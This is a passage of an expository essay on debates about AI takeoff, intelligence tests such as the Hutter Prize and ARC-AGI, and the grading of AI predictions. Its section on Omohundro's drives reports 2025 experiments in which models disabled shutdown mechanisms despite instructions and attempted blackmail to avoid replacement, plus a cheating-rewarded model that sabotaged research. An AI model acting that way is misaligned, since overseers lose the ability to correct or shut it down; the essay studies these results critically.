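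Loosemore and Goertzel's discussion of experiments does include something laboratories could measure today, the share of a project spent waiting on physical processes. An AI a thousand times faster than a human chemist may still have to wait for a crystal to grow, so the gain is limited, as it was with the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up. If waiting takes up half of a project, infinitely fast thinking can make the project only twice as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel add, reasonably, that a cleverer experimenter might find a way to avoid the wait.

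A reader of the blog had earlier proposed another check that did not require an AGI. Large technical jumps tend to be foreseeable in some detail, as when Ada Lovelace saw much of what general-purpose computers could do about a century before anyone built one. If a sudden jump to AGI were close, researchers should be able to describe it in more detail than "it uses Bayesian reasoning" and say what was still in the way. In 2008 Yudkowsky could not do this. He said he did not understand some basic things about self-modifying systems and knew of nobody who did. By the reader's test, this counted against a jump in the near future.

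### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, Yudkowsky tried to restate the disagreement in a form that data could address. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that MIRI also included in the book of the debate, examines returns on cognitive reinvestment. Cognitive reinvestment means improving thinking, through larger brains, faster computers or better algorithms, and using the results to make still better thinkers. The report asks how much additional thinking each investment produces, and whether that amount rises or falls from one round to the next. The rows in the table of growth laws above correspond to different answers.

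The report proposes that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't each write down the curves of return on investment they consider possible, and state which of them history has already falsified. The two sides could then discover that they disagree about, say, the effect of doubling the number of researchers. This improved on the 2008 debate, in which Hanson complained that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky's main argument. The proposal also meets the demand for a test before an explosion happens, since some of the curves describe brains, chips and programs that already exist.

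A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection kept enlarging it for several million years despite the energy it used, so the extra tissue must have remained useful. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that returns on brain size did not fall off steeply within that range. The argument has two weaknesses. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more surviving children, whether or not it leads to inventions, so bigger brains might have spread because they helped their owners outwit rivals. Also, only a species whose brains kept improving could ask about these returns, a bias that the report discusses.

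Moore's Law shows what engineers achieved with a growing amount of money and staff. The growing staff may be a sign that each doubling was harder than the last, and economists have since tried to estimate how much harder. Yudkowsky warned against just extending the trend. He cited the economist Robert Lucas, who had argued that a relationship observed between economic quantities under one government policy may no longer hold when the policy changes. In the same way, the history of chips may no longer be a guide to future progress once the engineers' brains are not fixed.

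Computer chess offers cleaner data, because programs have played many thousands of games on known hardware. It also shows that the choice of unit affects how quickly returns seem to diminish. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 points to a program's rating, ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the power, add 700 points. Measured by rating, returns seem to diminish badly, since each additional 70 points requires twice as much computing power as the last. But in the chess rating system, 70 points multiply the odds in a program's favour by about 1.5, and 700 points multiply them by about 56. Measured by odds, skill in the same games grows by the same factor with every doubling, and the returns look much better.

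The report does not settle which unit to use for intelligence or estimate a curve. Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem for others to work on. But he had at least moved the argument to questions that economists, biologists and programmers could each help answer with numbers, and whose answers could turn out to be wrong.

### The debate after 2013

Neither man changed his mind about the main question. In 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the subject, Hanson wrote that he still didn't see why a single system should suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In 2023 he was still arguing that the scenario needs several unlikely assumptions all to hold. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because a small team's fairly simple design had surpassed all human knowledge of Go within days. Hanson objected that Go is a single narrow task. Yudkowsky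 has since said that events turned out even further from Hanson's position than he himself had expected. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts catastrophe from superhuman AI but does not depend on an overnight takeoff.

Later developments have counted against some of their other beliefs. Hanson guessed that brain emulations would come before hand-coded AI, and he defended Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of knowledge. Language models arrived while emulation of a human brain was still far off, and they learned from text rather than from hand-entered facts. Yudkowsky was right to scorn Cyc, but he wrongly expected the decisive advance to come from insight into how intelligence works.

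Hanson has done better on leakage. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and their competitors were soon using it. Several companies in more than one country now have powerful models, and none has stayed far ahead for long. This is roughly what Hanson expected of a technology that people can copy. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if one company's models took over most of its research, because the company could keep the improvements to itself and Shulman's few months might then be enough.

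Nobody can yet measure Yudkowsky's k directly, but there is now a real example of the loop he described. When AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, a system built on language models improved the process that makes them, and engineers could measure by how much. A series of such measurements, covering everything that goes into building a new model, would be the kind of data that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asked for. The series would have to span several doublings before researchers could use it to distinguish straight-line growth from an explosion.

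## Tests and milestones proposed for general intelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast machine intelligence might grow, but neither had a quantity with which to measure that growth. Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure, but other people have proposed tests that a program could actually take, such as compressing an encyclopedia, attending preschool or solving puzzles that nobody has seen before. A useful test must be one that a general system passes and a narrow program fails, and most of the difficulty has been in designing tests that narrow programs fail.

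### Compressing text

In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends on the judge, and repeating the test is expensive. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney argued that compressing text perfectly is even harder than passing Turing's test, so the amount of compression could serve as an objective score instead.

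Prediction connects compression to intelligence. Suppose a program is given "roses are" and assigns "red" a probability of 1/2, "white" 1/4 and "rod" 1/1,024. Arithmetic coding divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths, so "red" might get the segment from 0 to 0.5 and "white" the one from 0.5 to 0.75. One binary digit is enough to identify the segment for "red", while "white" takes two and "rod" about ten. The program then divides the chosen segment in the same way for the next word. The decompressor runs the same predictor and gets the same probabilities, so it can turn the digits back into words. A word with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the length of the compressed file is essentially the predictor's logarithmic score with the minus sign removed.

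Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, explains why a perfect predictor could hold a conversation. If a machine knows how likely people are to write any given text, it can compare the probabilities of a question followed by each possible answer, and give each answer as often as a person would, so a judge could not tell it from a person. People can't compress files even though they are intelligent, but Mahoney argues that they already do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". They fail only at reproducing exactly the same probabilities a second time, which is easy for a computer.

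In 2006 Hutter began funding a prize for compressing the first 100 megabytes of English Wikipedia, and in 2020 he enlarged the file to a gigabyte. The score includes the size of the decompressor, since an entrant could otherwise hide a copy of the encyclopedia in it. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record as of April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024, with a total 5% smaller than that of the leading program in 2019.

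The contest sets no score at which the problem counts as solved. Mahoney wrote that a program that compressed the file as well as people can predict it would have solved the problem of modelling language, but nobody had measured how well people predict this file. For ordinary English he estimated about 1 bit per character, or 1.25 with capitals and punctuation. The 2024 record is 0.89, but the file contains a lot of markup that is easy to predict. The record therefore doesn't show that the winning program understands English better than its readers do, and nobody can say how far it is from human level.

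Understanding may also have little effect on the total size. If a program learned enough about the world to save 10 bits at each of 100,000 places in the text, its compressed file would shrink by about 0.1%, a tenth of the improvement needed to win money.

The idea behind the prize has been much more successful than the prize itself. In 2006 Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, and he expected knowledge entered by hand to keep failing. Modern language models have largely proved him right. But he also thought a gigabyte was the right amount of text, because it is roughly what a person reads and hears in a lifetime and a program with much more could succeed by just counting phrases. Developers have since trained models on thousands of times that amount.

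The prize's rules exclude such models. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would score far worse than a program that left the file uncompressed. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. Entrants have had to look for savings elsewhere. The developer of *cmix-obias*, a more recent submission, made an earlier program run 76% faster with 15 optimisations, then used the time saved for a larger neural component.

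*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* recommends dropping the penalty for model size and scoring frozen models on the edits people make to Wikipedia over the following month or year, which the models can't have memorised. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and would score only by improving on them. This would keep the best feature of compression as a test, its objective score, while removing the size penalty that made the score irrelevant to modern AI.

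### A preschool for machines

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) called for a much wider range of abilities in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Their roadmap, which had twelve contributors including Goertzel, grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They took their final goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who had said that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid jobs. They took the intermediate milestones from child development.

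In a virtual or physical preschool, the system would play with blocks and balls and talk to its teachers. At the high school stage, it would appear as a character on a big screen in a real classroom, work through the same textbook as the other students, and be graded on how it got along with them. A test suggested by a remark of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak would require a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee to the householder's taste.

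In one of the preschool tasks, Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Current language models can answer this easily. But psychologists have been giving children versions of the question for decades, and many of these versions are in the models' training text with their answers, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a four-year-old.

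In another task, which is harder to fake, the system learns to build a pyramid of blocks from demonstrations and rewards, and must learn faster when a teacher also gives it spoken instructions. A program already coded to build the pyramid would not improve with the instructions.

Adams and colleagues proposed a rough measure of progress, in which doing well on tasks covering 25% of their list of abilities, in several of the settings, would be interesting progress. Covering 50% would be very substantial progress, and at 90% the builders could claim to be close to general intelligence. The obvious way to cheat is to write a separate program for each task and a simple routine that chooses among them, which they called a "big switch statement". To make this harder, they preferred to use broad families of tasks, and to test systems with an arbitrary preschool or textbook rather than one chosen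 in advance.

The roadmap did not include a competition, because any ordering of the tasks would favour some approaches to AGI over others. This made it acceptable to researchers with very different designs, but it also meant that none of them had agreed to a result that would count as failure.

### Why partial progress may be invisible

Goertzel had already given a reason to expect a good design to score poorly while it is incomplete. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suppose that human-level AGI needs ten components that help one another. A system with all ten would work, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six could hardly do anything. Goertzel called this dependence among components cognitive synergy.

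The argument's second assumption is that, for any given task, somebody can write a much simpler program that does better than those six components. Goertzel and Wigmore found this plausible because they had noticed in their work on OpenCog that a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If both assumptions hold, narrow programs will beat an unfinished AGI on every intermediate test. They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive results along the way.

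Goertzel made a similar point about the Hutter Prize in the comments. He thought small improvements could come from adjusting existing compressors and dramatic ones from something like a human mind, but doubted there was much in between. The records since then fit his description of small improvements, with most between 1% and 2% better than the last.

The drawback of the argument is that weak results can no longer test a design. Suppose a good but unfinished design gives poor results in 95% of yearly trials and a hopeless one in 99%. Someone who started with an even chance that the design was good should lower it to 49% after one poor year and, if the trials are independent, to 40% after ten in a row, so a funder could wait a decade and learn very little. Goertzel and Wigmore admitted they had proved nothing, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

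There is some evidence against the strong synergy hypothesis and its suggestion that two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain, and many of these children can still walk, talk and go to school. Language models also improved visibly across many tasks from one generation to the next, long before anyone considered them human-level. Strong synergy may still occur in designs like OpenCog, which combine many distinct parts, but it does not seem to occur in every route to general ability.

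Several people suggested ways around the problem. On the AGI list, Russell Wallace said that a test of generality should combine many tasks. Goertzel replied that which system came first would depend on how the tasks were weighted. Loosemore, who largely agreed with Goertzel's argument, would have accepted a coffee-making robot only if it had a history of learning the simpler skills first. Goertzel pointed out that someone could program the finished skill into the robot and have it reveal the skill gradually.

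Goertzel then described a test he thought might work, in which the organisers would give each system a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch it learn them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their scores would then jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and improve steadily after that.

This prediction makes the hypothesis testable again. A program whose score on such tasks rose steadily from the start would count against it. To test a particular design, its designer would also have to list the components in advance and say which should cause the jump. If that component is working and the score stays flat, the design has failed. A version with another component is a new design that needs its own prediction. Goertzel (2014) nonetheless considered tests of partial progress much more problematic than tests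 of the final goal.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed the best-known test of this kind. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by using built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

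In simplified form, his measure divides the difficulty of the generalisation a task requires by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and its experience of the task, then averages the result over many tasks. Suppose two programs master a game of difficulty 10, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The first needs 4 units of experience and scores 10/(1 + 4) = 2, while the second needs 99 and scores 10/(1 + 99) = 0.1, although both now play equally well. The full definition, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on algorithmic information theory, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

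Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in the enclosed areas", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge beyond what small children have, such as the idea that objects persist. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

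*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The version consists of small video games with no instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, much as in the video-game test that Adams and colleagues proposed in 2012.

A player's score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions humans took by the number the player took, then squaring the result. The score is capped slightly above the human standard, and later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean slow learning or no learning. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes them all but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores 25%, while a model that plays the first two levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 20%.

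The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Each game was therefore solvable by someone, but a typical person might not be able to solve it.

The table lists some of the main results. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and it can also manage the model's memory or suggest strategies.

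| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner among 913 teams | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
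| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard harness | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

According to *PotARCin* (2026), the best models now solve almost all of ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed very low for a while after its launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in its title.

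### From a score to generality

Some of the early scores came from programs that could do nothing else. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of operations that its developers had written for these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 7 million parameters that reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which is about a hundred times smaller, starts each puzzle with random parameters and looks for the shortest description of the examples. It solves 20% of the puzzles, which gives some support to Mahoney's view of compression. These results support Goertzel's claim that narrow programs can make progress on any fixed test.

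Contamination, when a model's training data includes the test or something very similar, is harder to detect. In its written reasoning about an ARC puzzle, a version of Gemini 3 identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had given only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. Chollet and colleagues inferred that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether it had been included deliberately or how much it had raised the score.

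A developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles even if they never leak. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the correct solutions. After millions of these, a puzzle that is new to the model may still closely resemble one it has practised, so its skill would come from what Chollet calls experience.

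The designers responded by making the private games less like the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, and the official leaderboard ignores scores on the public set. The designers consider two games too similar if a single program could solve both in half the length of two separate programs.

Faulty tasks can also distort a score, for example when a player can win a level by pressing buttons at random. The foundation runs random players for up to a million steps and aims to reject any level that they beat more than once in 10,000 attempts. It is more lenient with the easy first levels. A random player wins one of these once in 355 attempts, but the first level of a five-level game carries only a fifteenth of the weight. The cap on scores limits the benefit of finding a shortcut that the designers missed.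 Human testers help identify games so obscure that a capable player would fail them.

Solving even a sound puzzle may not show that the solver has learned the rule. *PotARCin* therefore examines whether a model that produces the right grid can also use the rule in closely related tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

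Engineers can also tailor the harness to the test. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness whose developers had worked on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that the harness contained its developers' knowledge of particular games, and the foundation kept such results off its official leaderboard.

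### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that the official set-up had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. OpenAI used its own harness, which contained no advice about the games but preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With this harness, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

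By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness that gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so the way the system kept its memory affected the score on this test more than reasoning effort did.

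The Standard score is better for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparisons with people, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

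With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It wrote notes in its own compact code on where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. That prediction was specific enough to test, and it proved wrong within six months.

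Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 per attempt and another $5 if they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of earlier systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost more than a thousandfold. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so whether a system meets the definition depends partly on which resource is used to measure efficiency.

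OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". The foundation did not call the result AGI. ARC Prize points out that it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The test can therefore only count against a claim of generality, because a model that passes may still fail at other kinds of task. Failing a game that most people can learn shows that a model is not yet general in the foundation's sense.

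In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This impossibility can only be tested indirectly, by seeing whether designers try to create such tasks and fail. If several independent teams had a year and a fixed budget to find one, and none did, the condition would be met as far as anyone could check. ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for about five years and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months, though developers were also spending far more by then.

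ARC Prize is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people would fail these tests too, so a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.

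## How the early predictions have been scored

Claims about machine intelligence are harder to grade than the machines that ARC-AGI tests, because many of the people who made them gave neither a date nor a probability, and some denied that they were predicting anything. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) developed a method for grading such claims in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and tried it on five famous cases. Stuart Armstrong had earlier taken part in Mahoney's discussion of RSI on SL4.

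### Turning arguments into predictions

Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types. A timeline is a predicted date for a milestone. A scenario is a claim about what will follow if certain conditions hold, and a plan is a claim that a particular method will reach a particular goal. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about whole classes of AI, including claims that AI is impossible. Under this scheme, Good's intelligence explosion is a scenario and Yudkowsky's seed AI is a plan.

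The next step is to find the part of an argument that some observation could contradict. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence. This argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform, so it is unclear what experiment could count against it. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker, testable claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs, though Lucas might not accept this claim as his.

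The next step is to look for hidden assumptions. This is hard for trends with no known cause, such as Moore's Law, because they come with no stated assumptions. One way to find them is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the trend would still have held. Hanson's series of growth transitions did badly on this test. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for example, industry might have begun much later, so the dates of the transitions look accidental. Moore's Law did well, because few small changes to history would have broken it as long as the world kept its technology. The test is a good way to find assumptions, but it cannot replace data, because whoever runs it also makes up the alternative history.

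Predictions that gave a date for AI looked little better than guesses. A collection of predictions from 1950 to 2012 included 95 with dates. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, predicted in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that the optimism of the time would fade and that programs would have trouble with ambiguous language and context. Both predictions came true, largely for the reasons he gave. Ten years earlier, four leading experts had proposed the Dartmouth summer project to try to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems within two months.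 Armstrong and colleagues conclude that anyone who judged by expertise would have trusted the wrong predictions.

Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit and recommended thinking about non-digital machines instead. By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and language models have since handled most of the ambiguity that he thought digital computers could not handle. His claims had no dates, so they would have scored much higher in 1985 than in 2026.

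John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than the man does, however well it performed. His claim therefore can't be tested by performance, so Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions from the intuitions behind it: that philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design AI, that the symbol-manipulating programs of 1980 would not succeed, and that a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does. They mark the first two correct and the third too early to judge.

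The score for the prediction about philosophical progress is generous. Researchers moved away from hand-written symbols, but they got neural networks to work through more data and faster computers, with little help from philosophers. The prediction about brain-like components now looks doubtful, since language models on ordinary computers can pass for people in conversation. A defender could call a neural network brain-like, but Searle considered a simulated neuron just a program. None of this affects his original argument, which allowed that a program could perform perfectly.

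Armstrong and colleagues split the many predictions for 2009 in inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, taking them in random order and allowing Kurzweil two extra years. About 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers could not classify the rest. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

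Kurzweil's success rate of 42% means little by itself, because a forecaster can raise the rate by predicting the obvious. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a logarithmic score for him. Armstrong and colleagues found many of his statements quite specific and considered the result impressive. They credit it mainly to his method of extending trends in computing. The result does not test whether machines can take over the work of improving themselves.

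### Omohundro's drives

The last case is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would develop certain "drives", including one to improve themselves, even if nobody programmed them in. One of his examples is a chess computer whose only goal is to play well. It would play better with more intelligence and hardware, so it has a reason to improve itself and acquire resources. It couldn't win any more games if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because a version of itself with a different goal would win fewer games. Yudkowsky's seed AI improves itself because its designers built it to, but if Omohundro is right, an AI built for some other purpose might also start improving itself.

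Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's claim into a weak version, that an AI of ordinary design could develop these drives, and a strong version, that it very probably would. They consider the weak version nearly certain, because each change makes the chess computer better at chess and is therefore consistent with its programming. The strong version needs further assumptions, for which Omohundro offered little evidence.

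He assumed, for instance, that an AI would want to re-express its goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and then maximise the expected number. He based this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit anyone who chooses differently. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay 1 cent for any swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap that for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple. The agent then has the same fruit and 3 cents less, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

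The theorem doesn't show that an agent with inconsistent preferences would change them. The agent loses money only if it meets a trader who exploits the inconsistency, and people with inconsistent preferences rarely fall for the same trick repeatedly. Becoming a strict maximiser is also risky, because the agent would sacrifice anything its new utility function left out for the smallest gain in what it included. An agent that did not fully understand its own values might therefore sensibly refuse. The pressure to become a strict maximiser is greatest where competitors are looking for weaknesses.

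Saying that an AI maximises a utility function does not by itself predict anything, because any sequence of actions maximises some function. For example, a machine that never moves maximises a function that rewards staying still. Omohundro's argument works only if the functions of real AIs are simple enough that nearly all of them lead to similar behaviour, and if the drives he predicts are strong enough to override everything else. People may be a counterexample, since many turn down power and some deliberately avoid improving their reasoning. Omohundro would have to show that AIs will differ from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

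Armstrong and colleagues therefore value the argument more as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also think it is useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves, because a designer can use it to explain where a particular AI would behave differently from the model. Critics of a related claim, that most AIs would be dangerous, keep proposing easy solutions that turn out to have flaws, and Armstrong and colleagues count this in the claim's favour. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the claim's defenders were the ones who found the flaws.

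Experiments in 2025 strongly supported the weak claim. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed not to interfere. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

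The same experiments give the strong claim much less support. Palisade's results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models in an early version of the test stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. Anthropic had deliberately left its models few other ways to reach their goals. All these models were also trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so they may be imitating those stories. Omohundro's argument would apply even to a machine trained on no such stories. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded for cheating fits the strong claim better, but it sabotaged their work only occasionally.

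None of these experiments tested the drive towards self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code because its developers instruct it to, so it provides no evidence about whether a system would do this unasked.

### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

Omohundro's argument relies on a theory that capable minds act roughly as if they were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky holds a strong form of this theory. He thinks any system able to solve enough hard, unfamiliar problems will weigh outcomes by value and likelihood and choose its plans accordingly, whether or not its builders intended this. In a 2021 online chat about the theory, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky for evidence in the form of successful predictions.

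Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory makes few new predictions, because people had usually made the same ones already on shallower grounds. For example, it implies that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. Similarly, evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy sex, which everyone already knew. The one prediction he gave about the future was that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the paths that lead to them, and use the product to divide limited resources among conflicting plans.

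Ngo replied that any theory can fit facts that everyone knows, and that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits old data. He argued that a theory deep enough to support such strong claims about AGI should have led to discoveries in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, with less confidence than a map would give him. Acting on such a guess is sensible, but it gives other people no reason to trust his guess over their own.

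In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to Yudkowsky's prediction. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better than smaller models' did. This is some evidence for his prediction, but choosing between two descriptions is very different from dividing resources among plans, and a model could have learned consistent preferences from human writing.

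Another reader of the transcript asked for an example of a nontrivial prediction of the theory, and someone offered one about bacteria. Suppose a cell can turn chemical A into B and B back into A, and the round trip burns energy. A cell that ran both reactions at once would end up with the same chemicals and less energy, so the theory predicts that it will suppress one of them. More generally, biologists should be able to give each chemical a value such that the cell avoids reactions that lower the total value. If a cell seemed to break this rule, the person who offered the prediction expected biologists to find that the cell was doing something useful that nobody had noticed. A third reader compared this to an engine that seems to beat the thermodynamic limit, which would make an engineer look for a hidden source of energy.

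This resembles the story of the man who claims to have a dragon in his garage and has an excuse for every failed test. But the excuse about bacteria is itself a prediction, because its author added that finding nothing would be a very big strike against the theory. Astronomers have used the same defence twice, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it, and in 1915 Einstein showed that Newton's theory was at fault.

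A theory defended this way can therefore still be refuted, provided people agree beforehand how hard to look and what would count as a find. Suppose a year's search would turn up a hidden use for the wasted energy 80% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A search that finds nothing then favours the critics by 3 to 1. But if biologists are ingenious enough to think of some use 80% of the time whether or not the theory is true, the search does not test it.

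Bacteria suit this kind of test because the values belong to chemicals that biologists can measure. Yudkowsky's version for AI does not specify what the values may belong to, so every possible behaviour fits it. A success with bacteria would also show only that natural selection removes waste, and training a neural network might not.

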